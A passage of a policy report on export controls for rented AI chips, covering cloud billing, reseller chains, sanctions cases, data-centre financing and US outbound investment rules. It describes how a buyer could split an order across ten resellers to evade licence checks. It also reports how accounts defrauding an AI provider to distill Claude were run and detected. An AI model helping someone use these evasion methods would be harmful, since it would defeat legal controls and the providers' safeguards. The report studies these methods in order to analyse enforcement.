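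Satellite images provide a partial check, since they are good evidence of a data center's size but don't show who uses it. *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, up from 282,000 in April. The estimate is based on images of buildings and cooling equipment and on the company's disclosures about its power supply. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. ChinaTalk infers from DayOne's accounts that the tenant is probably ByteDance, because a company with a leading short-video platform provides 69 percent of revenue. The campus is about 770 times the size of the American limit, though ByteDance might be able to claim part of it under the exception for systems that recommend videos.

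Renting has also replaced purchases that Washington would not approve. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without acting on it. ChinaTalk estimates that the purchases would have roughly matched China's entire pool of rented computing power.

ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented computing the rule actually stops would delay China's growth in large-scale computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping about half would therefore cause a six-month delay. The estimate covers chips, not the quality of the AI models companies train on them, and the delay in model quality would probably be shorter.

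### What each way of paying tells the provider

Cloud credit covers long commitments, computing that customers use before paying, and balances that they buy in advance or receive free. How much the provider has to find out about the customer depends on the type of credit.

A customer who pays by card has to give little more than a name, a billing address, an email and usually a phone number. The first digits of the card identify the bank that issued it, so the provider can tell when a customer who claims to be in Singapore is using a card from Shanghai. A prepaid card from a third country hides the connection to Shanghai. Providers accept so little information because they limit how much a new card customer can spend, and few will let one start hundreds of AI chips on the first day.

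Customers with bigger bills ask for an invoice at the end of the month, with perhaps 30 days to pay. The provider is then lending to them, which gives it a commercial reason to investigate. It will normally want the company's registered name and tax number, and it may want financial accounts or a credit report. These usually reveal the company's direct owner but may not reveal who owns that owner, because a credit department needs to know who will pay the bill and doesn't need to know which government might use the service.

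A multi-year commitment involves lawyers and engineers on both sides, and the provider learns how many chips the customer wants, where, how they should connect and often what they are for. Large customers pay part of the price in advance. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said in its 2025 prospectus that customers typically prepay 15 to 25 percent of the contract's value. Tencent's payment to Oracle would have been about 30 percent, or $2.1 billion. Because these contracts are so large, a provider that does not know who its customer is has probably chosen not to find out.

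Providers have less reason to ask who a customer is when the customer prepays, because they don't risk going unpaid. A bank transfer still gives the sender's name, but some platforms take cryptocurrency, and then the provider may have only a wallet address. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, placed more than 300 H100 servers in Brisbane and soon had them working for a Beijing company. He told reporters in 2024 that even he might not know who a buyer was, according to Globes. Chinese buyers on such platforms often added a Singapore subsidiary as a further layer between themselves and the provider.

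Providers give free credit, often to start-ups, to win future business. They ask for evidence that the start-up is real, such as the name of an investor, so they know more about a founder with $100,000 of free credit than about a stranger who has paid the same amount in tokens.

### What a customer loses when the credit stops

Suppose a provider bills monthly in arrears and gives the customer 30 days to pay. On average, the customer pays for an hour of computing 45 days after using it. If the provider instead demands each month's payment in advance, the customer pays an average of 15 days before using it. Withdrawing credit therefore makes the customer pay 60 days earlier.

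Infobae reported that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in August 2026. At about 730 hours a month, renting 758 H100s, the smallest number that exceeds the American limit, costs 758 × 730 × $2.35, or about $1.3 million a month. At an interest rate of 10 percent, paying each bill 60 days sooner costs about $21,400 a month. That is 1.6 percent of the bill, too little to matter much to a company that can afford the chips.

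A start-up renting one server with eight H100s pays about $13,700 a month. The interest it loses is also 1.6 percent, but it must find roughly $27,000 in cash before it can earn that money from its own customers. If it was relying on a free balance of $100,000, enough for a little over seven months, it loses the whole project. The customers this measure stops use about a hundredth of the computing power that worries the American government.

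Large customers depend much more on long commitments. Tencent's contract came to about $1.60 per chip-hour, against the one-year price of $2.35. The comparison is rough because nobody has disclosed which chips Tencent was renting, but at the one-year price 100,000 chips would cost about $660 million more a year. Customers without a commitment may also be unable to get thousands of connected chips at any price, because providers reserve them for customers who commit.

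Providers themselves have begun to tighten terms for Chinese customers. Under one proposal, Moonshot would pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, a person familiar with the talks told CNBC, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer that might lose its legal access next year is a poor credit risk, however much money it has. The larger upfront payment protects the provider if it has to end the contract, and it favours Alibaba and Tencent over smaller developers.

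### One order through ten resellers

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants those 758 H100s without being asked about a licence. It sets up subsidiaries under different names, and they rent the chips from ten resellers, which rent them from data centres. Each reseller supplies 75 or 76 chips and charges about $130,000 a month.

The banks see ten payments for cloud services between companies in, say, Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai. None is large for a technology firm, and the payments don't show how many chips were rented. A bank that handled all ten might connect them if the subsidiaries shared an address, but ten banks handling one payment each would not.

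Each reseller knows that a new customer wants about 76 chips, roughly a tenth of the limit. If it checks who owns the customer, it may find that the owner is in Shenzhen, but it cannot learn about the other nine orders. The chip seller knows even less, because it sold the chips to the data centre long before.

What a data-centre operator can notice depends on what the customer is doing. Training one model takes a single cluster, so if a customer rents the servers through ten tenants, whoever installs the cables will see that supposedly unrelated tenants want their servers connected. A finished model can run separately on each group of 76 chips, so the customer can spread the groups across ten buildings in five countries without any operator seeing anything unusual.

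The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to prepare for this by totalling the computing power of each group of related customers across linked sites. It also recommends contract terms that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the data centre audit the reseller and cut it off. Such terms help against a reseller that has something to lose, but they work only within one operator's business, and no authority combines the ten sets of records.

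### Two settlements over sanctioned users

In American sanctions cases, providers have missed violations involving much smaller sums. SAP, the German business-software company, disclosed its own violations and settled with three US agencies in April 2021 for more than $8 million, including $2.13 million to the Treasury. Between about 2011 and 2017, American cloud companies that SAP had bought let some 2,360 users in Iran log in. The invoices looked ordinary because the paying customers were largely firms in other countries with staff or affiliates in Iran.

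SAP had the evidence in its own computers, because each login carries an internet address that usually indicates the user's country. Its internal auditors had warned as early as 2006 that the company did not check where people were downloading its software, but SAP started blocking Iranian addresses only in 2015. It had also learned, while buying the cloud companies, that their sanctions checks were weak, and it let them keep operating separately.

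In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay the Treasury about $3 million to settle 1,339 apparent violations from 2012 to 2019, most of them sales to blocked Russian companies or users in Crimea. The sales totaled about $12.1 million, an average of roughly $9,000 each. Microsoft often checked names but had the wrong ones, partly because it sold much of this through partner firms that did not always pass on the final customer's name. When it had the name, its screening could miss one written in Cyrillic or an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. In one case, employees in Russia appear to have re-entered a rejected customer under a different name.

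Both companies had lawyers, screening software and years to find the problem. A Chinese parent two or three companies up the ownership chain is harder to spot than an Iranian internet address. But an annual contract for 758 chips is worth $15.6 million, more than all of Microsoft's offending sales combined, so a provider can afford to investigate it properly.

### Russia without Western clouds and cards

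Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon and Google closed their clouds to new customers in Russia, and Microsoft suspended new sales there. Existing customers mostly stayed connected. Microsoft cut Russian companies off from dozens of cloud products only in March 2024, after the EU had banned the supply of business-management and design software, so the biggest users had two years to move.

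Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Russia in March 2022. Their cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, so a programmer in Moscow could no longer use them to pay a foreign cloud company, even if the company was willing to serve Russians. The same cards kept working inside Russia because the country had moved domestic card payments onto its own system after sanctions in 2014. Some Russians opened accounts in Kazakhstan or Turkey to get a foreign card, and others paid agents to settle their subscriptions.

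Russian cloud companies took over much of the business. iKS-Consulting, a Russian market research firm, estimated that the country's market for cloud infrastructure grew by about a third in 2023. Part of that growth came from higher prices. Jiao and Wei compared banks that lost Swift with similar banks that did not, but nobody has done the same for firms that lost a Western cloud. Still, storage and web hosting need only ordinary servers, which Russia could buy through middlemen. A Russian company that wants thousands of connected Blackwell chips cannot replace a Western cloud as easily at home.

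### Barred users and borrowed accounts

AI companies sell computing indirectly, as answers from their models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests to its programming interface from China and other countries where it does not offer service. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barred companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from countries it does not serve from using its services, wherever those companies were located.

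Intermediaries responded by opening accounts and reselling access. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could match. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests made to collect training data with ordinary customers' requests.

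Anthropic favours tighter controls on China and has an interest in the accusation, but its description of how it found the accounts is informative. The accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times, and in DeepSeek's case some shared payment methods. The payment data became useful once Anthropic could compare it with customers' activity, which no bank could have done. Anthropic detected the largest campaign, run by the developer MiniMax and responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, while it was still under way.

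In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) measured how well national blocks work by looking for ChatGPT's style in scientific preprints, which are papers that researchers post before a journal accepts them. They trained a classifier on abstracts before and after ChatGPT polished them, and tested it on papers whose authors admitted using AI. By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT. The rate was 7.7 percent higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, such as China and Russia, than elsewhere. This difference appeared before a major legal alternative was widely available in China.

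The study establishes that many people got round the block, but not that the block increased use. Scientists who write English as a second language have more reason to want help, and many of them work in the blocked countries. Without the block, the gap might have been wider.

Italy offers a cleaner comparison because its ban on ChatGPT was sudden. The service became unavailable there at the end of March 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the daily output of programmers in Italy and in other European countries, using more than 8,000 accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that hide a person's location rose at the same time.

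These users needed only a web browser and perhaps a few dollars a month. Someone renting 758 chips leaves many more records, including a contract and a $1.3 million bill. The studies therefore apply to small accounts, and to resellers who can gather thousands of them.

### Test purchases of spam-advertised goods

An investigator can pose as a customer rather than wait for a bank or provider to notice a forbidden sale. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues did this in *Click Trajectories* (2011) with the drugs, fake watches and pirated software advertised in spam. They followed links from nearly a billion web addresses in spam and grouped the sites behind them into 45 sales programmes. They then placed 120 orders with special Visa cards whose issuer could tell them which bank had collected the money. Of these orders, 76 were authorised and 56 were settled.

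The researchers identified thirteen banks, but just three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for about 95 percent of the spam that could be traced to a purchase. A spammer could replace a blocked web address in minutes for about a dollar, but finding a new bank willing to take card payments for such goods took days or weeks and cost far more. The researchers proposed that banks in Western countries refuse certain card payments to those few banks.

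*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked what happened when brand owners and researchers made test purchases and reported the sellers' banks to the card networks. Some sellers' programmes lost their merchant accounts faster than they could replace them and closed. Others began checking their customers to avoid test buyers, but lost genuine sales as a result.

Payments were a bottleneck for pill sellers because their customers were ordinary people with Visa cards who were not going to open a foreign bank account to buy pills, so sellers had to accept the customers' usual way of paying. A company renting chips from a data centre in Johor is willing to pay in yuan, dollars or tokens, through whatever bank the data centre prefers. Both sides want the deal, and either can change the payment method.

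Test purchases could show which chip rental companies check their customers. An investigator could apply through a Singapore company with a Chinese parent and see which ones ask about the parent. This works only with companies that take orders from strangers. SemiAnalysis tests rental services, but Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *MegaSpeed* that they could not get access to any of Megaspeed's. They name Alibaba as its primary customer, and a company with one very large customer has little need to sell to the public.

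### The bottleneck at the chip seller

Renters can choose from many banks and hundreds of data centres, but most of the chips come from Nvidia. A data centre that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has to stay on good terms with the company, which gives Nvidia a power over rentals that no bank has.

In the summer of 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia told cloud partners around the world that at least 51 percent of their business must come from customers outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. It gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to future contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* adds that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. The company has also cut the number of approved buyers in Asia by more than half. Partners must join a chip-tracking system to keep their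 official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

The 51 percent requirement is close to the more-than-half test that BIS now reads into the 2023 control, but it does not match the November limit. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers and meet Nvidia's requirement, though that is more than six times the American limit. A provider with 1,000 could rent them only 490, although the law would allow 757.

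The US government knew less than Nvidia about these rentals. Stanciuc's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that BIS's enforcement staff began in August to list the countries where Chinese firms were using chips remotely. The review followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the best American ones. As the scandal over Megaspeed grew, Chinese firms expected a crackdown. Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that some were asking data centres to reserve capacity for them.

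After the rule came out, chip sellers went further than it required. They told neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying, even if only part of their capacity went to those customers, according to Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Two people told CNBC that sellers were looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Like the banks that stopped taking Russian payments for dishwashers, the sellers found it safer to rule out all customers from one country than to count each customer's chips.

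Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect Malaysian data centres to shift towards American tenants, who can import chips without a licence. The Malaysian government has told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and six related companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

That instruction is easy to follow because it lists seven names, but finding the unnamed customers will take longer. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many chips they import, and the ministry is collecting customer information. The government does not expect to bring the data-centre bill to parliament until 2027.

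## Restricting the capital that builds data centres

A company that rents out AI chips has to buy them long before its customers have paid to use them. Most such companies cover the gap with outside funding. A state that cannot identify the final users might therefore try to control the lenders, but this would work only if the companies could not build without those lenders.

### Where the money comes from

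Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, estimates that the largest cloud companies covered nearly all of their data-centre spending with their own cash in 2023, but only about 60 percent of the $786 billion build-out in 2026. The companies' own bonds supply about 22 percent, and the other 18 percent comes from separate financing vehicles and private credit, meaning investment funds that lend directly to companies. Bahure treats the total as firm and the split as an estimate. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast about $3 trillion of data-centre spending by 2028, half of it from the big cloud companies' own cash, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*

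Firms that only build and lease data centres have much less cash. They often borrow from a syndicate, a group of lenders that each take a share of one loan. In November 2026 the London developer Pure DC arranged to borrow $780 million, with room for another $1.1 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Oaktree-backed Pure DC lines up USD 1.9 bn financing framework* (2026). The six lenders are Citigroup, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the Dutch bank ABN Amro, Japan's Sumitomo Mitsui, the French investor Infranity and an arm of the German insurer Allianz. If Washington told American banks to stop lending to such a developer, five of the six could keep lending unless it threatened them too. Mason (2026) reports for S&P Global that smaller banks also join these syndicates.

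Lenders may finance the building and the chips separately. A&O Shearman's *How data center financing rewrites the rulebook* calls these the "shell" and the "core". A building lasts for decades, but PE Insights' *Private capital floods $7tn AI data centre boom* puts the life of an AI chip at about seven years, so a lender that relies on the chips has to get its money back faster.

CoreWeave, the American company that rents out AI chips, made the chip-backed loan common. A typical one works like this:

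1. CoreWeave sets up a separate company to own a batch of chips and the customer contracts for using them.
2. Lenders promise that company a sum and pay it out in stages as it buys the chips.
3. The customers' payments go towards the loan before CoreWeave can take any profit.
4. If the payments stop, the lenders can seize the chips and take over the contracts.

CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in 2023, $7.5 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in March 2026, mostly from investment firms such as Blackstone and Magnetar, according to *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The banks JPMorgan and MUFG arranged another $2.6 billion in August. That loan lasts five years, but the customers behind it have committed for only about three on average, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). For the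 final two years, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding someone else to rent the chips.

Chip sellers also provide finance, in ways that a ban on bank lending would not cover. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing time that CoreWeave could not sell until 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This makes CoreWeave a safer borrower, much as a guarantee from an export credit agency would. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Nvidia would also put up to $2 billion into a $20 billion vehicle that would buy Nvidia's chips and lease them to the AI developer xAI.

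### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion, a 2.1-gigawatt data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, is one of the largest single projects with published financing. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company, Beignet Investor, to own it. *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, a High Yield Harry newsletter on credit markets, reports $27.3 billion of loans led by the bond investor PIMCO and $2.45 billion of equity from Blue Owl. Lenders supplied about 92 percent of the $29.75 billion total. Blue Owl holds 80 percent of the joint venture and Meta 20 percent.

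The money pays for the buildings, power and cooling. Meta buys the chips separately, so lenders cover less than 92 percent of the cost of the whole campus. Meta leases the site for four years at a time and has promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it leaves and the site has lost too much value. PIMCO and the others are relying on Meta to pay the rent, even though Meta is not the borrower.

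Hyperion is better evidence that Meta preferred outside money than that it needed it, because Meta could have borrowed in its own name or built more slowly from its earnings. The separate company keeps most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet. It also makes the lenders harder to trace, since a bank can be several contracts away from the chips it helps to pay for. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing AI infrastructure boom on and off balance sheet borrowing* notes that insurers and private credit funds lend to such vehicles and that banks provide them with credit lines.

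### Builders with and without cash

CoreWeave, which owes about $50 billion, shows how much a builder can depend on lenders. In October 2026 investors became so worried about its debts that some of its bonds yielded 15 to 16 percent. Insuring its debt against default cost about 12 percent of the insured amount a year. A strategist at the bank SMBC told Reuters that investors would still finance data centres far from completion but wanted more compensation.

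No government had restricted CoreWeave's credit, but a partial financing ban would also raise borrowing costs. By the instalment formula used earlier for loan bans, repaying $1 billion over five years costs about $237 million a year at 6 percent and $302 million at 15.5 percent. The 27 percent increase would rule out projects with thin margins. CoreWeave's loans against chips and customer contracts should carry interest rates below its bond yields, because the lenders can seize those assets if it defaults. If lenders stopped lending altogether, CoreWeave could not pay for its expansion from its own income.

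The biggest companies would build more slowly if they lost all outside funding. On Bahure's figures, internal cash would cover about $470 billion of this year's $786 billion build-out, and companies could find more by cutting payments to shareholders. Carrier Management (2026) reports that even Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are not prepared to pay with their own cash alone, but they might keep building if they had no other choice. No government is likely to cut off all lending for data centres. A ban on particular borrowers would not restrict these companies unless it named one of them, and that company would still have most of its budget.

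The same difference exists in China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large profitable businesses, while younger developers such as Moonshot depend on investors. A ban on lending to Chinese AI companies would hurt Moonshot more than Alibaba, although Alibaba can rent far more chips. But the companies that both rent from often borrow, and lenders can refuse to lend to those companies.

### American limits on investing in Chinese companies

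Since 2 January 2025 the United States has restricted a different kind of capital, American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips or quantum technology. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* bans some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others within 30 days. The rule applies to American people and companies, who must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign firms they control from making banned investments. A company outside China can count as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least 50 percent of it.

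For AI, the line between the two tiers depends on the model's purpose and on how many operations went into training it. The notification threshold is 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s running continuously could perform in under 12 days. Investments are banned above 10^25, the same number as in the EU's AI Act. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) adds that when a developer trains a model by transferring knowledge from another model, both training runs count. Investment in a start-up that trained its model this way from a large American one could therefore be banned, even if the start-up's own training run was small.

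In October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing the two tiers for AI with a flat ban, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains.

| What the Chinese company does | Rule since January 2025 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trains AI with more than 10^25 operations (10^24 if mostly on biological data), or develops it for military or mass-surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
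| Trains AI with more than 10^23 operations, or develops it for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots | Notify | Banned |
| Develops any other AI | No restriction | Banned |
| Designs or makes advanced chips | Banned | Banned, with more types of chip |
| Designs or makes other chips | Notify | Notify |
| Develops quantum computers | Banned | Banned, along with quantum algorithms and applications |

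A deal that needs only a notification becomes a banned one if the company is on certain government lists, including the Entity List.

The current rule does not cover ordinary loans. It covers shares, joint ventures, new factories, certain stakes in foreign funds, and debt that the lender can convert into shares or that gives it a share of profits or a board seat. An American bank could lend a Chinese AI company $1 billion for servers without breaking the rule, though export law would still restrict the servers. The bank may also accept the company's shares as security. But if the company defaults and the bank takes the shares, that can count as a new investment under the rule.

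The Treasury concentrates on shares because American investors also bring benefits such as management advice, contacts and a reputation that attracts other investors. Lenders bring much less of this. The rule was therefore designed to keep American expertise away from Chinese companies, and it leaves open the loans that pay for much of the world's large-scale computing. The proposed rule would add an explicit exception for bank lending, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

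Americans may also buy listed shares and put up to $2 million into a fund that invests in these companies. They may put in more if the fund agrees by contract not to use their money for covered deals. These exceptions do not apply if the investor gets more influence over the company than an ordinary minority shareholder. In December 2024 the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell.

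Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) says that the law lasts seven years, extends the restrictions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and adds hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the covered sectors. The law also authorises sanctions on some Chinese companies themselves. The October proposal would put the law into effect, add biotechnology, and drop the criminal penalties from the regulations.

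Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the flat ban on AI investment to how fast AI is changing, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single computing threshold. The proposal would also cover companies that Chinese people can direct even if they own less than half. Rhodium thinks this is a response to Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an American firm's investment in it. The law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

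### Whether investment fell

US Treasury officials had expected investors to send them about 318 notifications a year. According to the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), about 100 arrived in the first 21 months, compared with the roughly 560 expected over that period. Some American investors may have given up on Chinese deals, others may have failed to report them, or the forecast may have been too high.

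In October 2026 the Treasury imposed its first fine under the programme, $200,000, on Amidi, the parent of a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator. A Chinese fund that Amidi controls had put a little over $90,000 into a Shanghai robotics company. The investment was legal, but the fund had not notified the Treasury of it.

Venture investment in China fell sharply, but too early for the rule to have caused it. Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion from venture investors in 2021 and $7.8 billion in 2023, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China's AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors* (2026). President Biden signed the order behind the rule in August 2023. That month Reuters, using data from the research firm PitchBook, reported that American venture investment in China in all sectors had dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. Beijing's crackdown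 on its technology companies and rising American interest rates are more likely causes, and investors may also have expected restrictions.

Early-stage companies lost the most investment. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) reports that the value of early-stage AI deals in China fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while investment in larger companies held up better. That matters because young companies probably gain the most from the advice and contacts that the Treasury wanted to withhold. But the figures combine American investors with those of other nationalities.

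Since then the total has risen sharply. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan (about $16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, 185 percent more than a year earlier, according to Zero2IPO figures in OODA Loop's *China's AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter* (2026). Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax led the rise. Zero2IPO, a Beijing research firm, also counts private equity, so its figures are not directly comparable with PitchBook's. They still cast doubt on the idea that the rule left Chinese AI short of money.

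It is less clear whose money replaced the Americans'. The Chinese government and state-owned banks put 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) into a third national chip fund in May 2024, and in 2025 Beijing announced a venture fund meant to draw in about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. These sums are larger than anything American venture firms were investing in China, but China might have spent them even without the American rule. Z.ai and MiniMax also sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and once those shares were trading, Americans could buy them under the exception for listed companies. K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the proposal keeps this exception, so it would mainly affect unlisted companies.

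State money may be a poorer substitute than one would expect from the totals. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) found that Chinese start-ups seemed less likely to succeed if their backer was a fund manager wholly owned by the government. The finding predates the current AI boom, and the state may have chosen weaker companies or ones with goals other than profit. Any loss from worse investment decisions would take years to appear.

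A stronger ban on American investors could cover a large share of the world's venture investment in AI. They supplied about 56 percent of it in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). But much of that money went to American companies, and withdrawing American capital from China matters only to companies that cannot raise enough in Shanghai or Hong Kong.

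### Loans with conditions attached

A government can also use credit to steer buyers towards its own technology without banning anyone else's. In May 2021 Ethiopia awarded a telecoms licence to a group led by Safaricom of Kenya and its parent companies, Vodafone and Vodacom. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender for projects in poorer countries, had offered to lend the group up to $500 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that the group could not spend the loan on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

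The group won, but the condition does not seem to have kept Chinese equipment out. Safaricom's Ethiopian company bought from Huawei as well as Nokia, and there is no public sign that it ever drew the American loan.

A conditional loan has to be worth more to the borrower than the equipment it gives up. Suppose, hypothetically, that a borrower needs $500 million for ten years and can pay 5 percent interest on an American loan or 8 percent on a commercial one. The American loan saves about $9.8 million a year, which is worth about $66 million at signing. If Huawei would supply $500 million of equipment for 25 percent less, the borrower saves $125 million by refusing the loan. A borrower with other sources of credit might therefore refuse. A borrower that cannot raise the money elsewhere would probably accept, as the need condition predicts.

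China had used credit in Ethiopia for years. The state telecoms company signed a $1.5 billion deal with ZTE in 2006 and deals worth $1.6 billion with ZTE and Huawei in 2013. The Chinese suppliers arranged the finance, so the company got the network without paying for it first. In 2009 the state-owned China Development Bank also agreed to make up to $30 billion available to Huawei and its foreign customers. A buyer who takes this kind of loan has already chosen Huawei, so the loan doesn't need a clause excluding rivals such as Nokia.

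The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, works in a similar way. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, models and security tools. Selected groups can ask for help from the government's public lenders, including EXIM, whose ExportSI programme finances the hardware. The packages must comply with export controls, but buyers can still use other money to order Chinese chips.

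American lenders have an advantage with AI chips that they lacked in Ethiopia, because many buyers already prefer Nvidia's products to Huawei's. A loan mainly helps buyers who want the chips but cannot afford them, and does little to change a wealthy buyer's mind. Once the chips are installed, the lender has a say in their use only if the contract provides for one.

### A loan to a data centre in Malaysia

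Take a Singapore bank that signed a $300 million loan in June 2026 with a Malaysian company building a $400 million data centre. The owners put in the rest. The site's 8,000 H200 chips arrived by September, when shipping them to Malaysia did not require a licence, and its first customers were a Malaysian bank and an Australian software firm. In March 2027 a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen rents 2,800 of the chips. That is almost four times the limit in the November 2026 rule, but the data centre does not apply for a licence.

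The loan was lawful when the bank signed it. The American investment rule does not cover it, because the bank is not American, the loan carries no equity rights, and the borrower is not Chinese. Even for investments that the rule covers, an investor has no continuing duty under Treasury guidance to monitor a company after the deal closes.

General Prohibition Ten, the American rule against knowingly financing an unlawful export, has no such cut-off. If the bank learns of the unlicensed customer in 2028, it cannot safely lend more money for those chips. It is less clear whether the bank may keep collecting repayments, because it lent the money before the violation. No published case settles this, so a cautious bank would ask BIS.

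The lending bank is better placed to find out who the customers are than a bank that only moves payments. It reads the large customer contracts because the repayments depend on them, and it may control the account that customers pay into. It would see that a new Singapore company provided about a third of the income. It might not learn of that company's parent in Shenzhen unless it asked, but failing to ask about such an important customer could look like wilful avoidance.

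A bank learns less about individual tenants when it lends to a whole company. STT GDC, which runs data centres in 12 countries including Malaysia, is negotiating a S$3.1 billion loan (about US$2.4 billion) with banks including Standard Chartered, DBS, OCBC and UOB, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore's STT GDC eyes $3.1 billion loan, adds to AI debt binge*. The banks plan to rely on the company's assets in general, so one tenant in Malaysia would hardly affect their decision.

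The loan contract can make up for some of this. The LSTA, the trade body for the American loan market, offers its members sample clauses on the investment rules in *Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). A bank worried about tenants could write its own:

- The data centre must get the bank's consent before it rents more than, say, 500 chips to one customer or group of related customers.
- Every three months it must report the total computing power available to companies with parents in restricted countries, including through resellers.
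- The bank can send an auditor to check the customer records.
- If the data centre needs a licence and does not have one, the bank can stop further payments and demand early repayment.

The last clause is weaker than it looks because by 2027 the bank has paid out the whole loan, and demanding early repayment may bankrupt the borrower. The consent clause is more useful because it applies before the customer moves in, but it depends on the data centre's operator telling the truth.

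At 6 percent over five years, the data centre owes the bank about $71 million a year. Suppose it has $100 million a year left after running costs. If it has to drop the Shenzhen customer and loses $35 million of that, it is about $6 million short of its annual payment. After two payments it still owes about $190 million. If the bank then sells the chips and the building for $140 million, the bank loses about $50 million.

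The bank could have difficulty selling the chips, because General Prohibition Ten covers sales as well as loans. It would probably need BIS's permission to sell the 2,800 chips that the Shenzhen company used. It could sell the other 5,200 more freely, though not to a Chinese buyer without a licence. Meanwhile the chips would be losing value. If the bank had knowingly financed the violation, it could also be fined.

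If the bank charges the same margin as STT GDC's lenders, 1.65 percentage points above the benchmark rate, it earns about $5 million on the loan in the first year. A $50 million loss would equal ten years of that income. The bank therefore has good reason to insist on the consent clause, or to refuse to lend to data centres that are likely to seek Chinese customers.

The data centre's operator could then ask its Chinese customer to pay for the chips in advance, as Alibaba appears to have paid Megaspeed. The operator would no longer need the bank, and nobody outside the deal would have a contractual right to ask who was using the chips.

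## What the restrictions cost the countries that impose them

A restriction gives the people it inconveniences a reason to look for money, banks and chips that the restricting state does not control. Jacob Lew, then the US Treasury Secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could threaten the central role of the US financial system and make later sanctions less effective. A state that imposes restrictions can therefore lose some of its future power, in addition to losing sales and facing retaliation.

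### Does using the dollar as a weapon weaken it?

Lew's warning depends on four premises:

1. American power over foreign payments comes from foreigners' use of the dollar.
2. Each use of that power makes the dollar riskier even for people whom no sanction names.
3. Those people can switch to something else at a cost they can bear.
4. They stay away afterwards, so the next restriction affects fewer payments.

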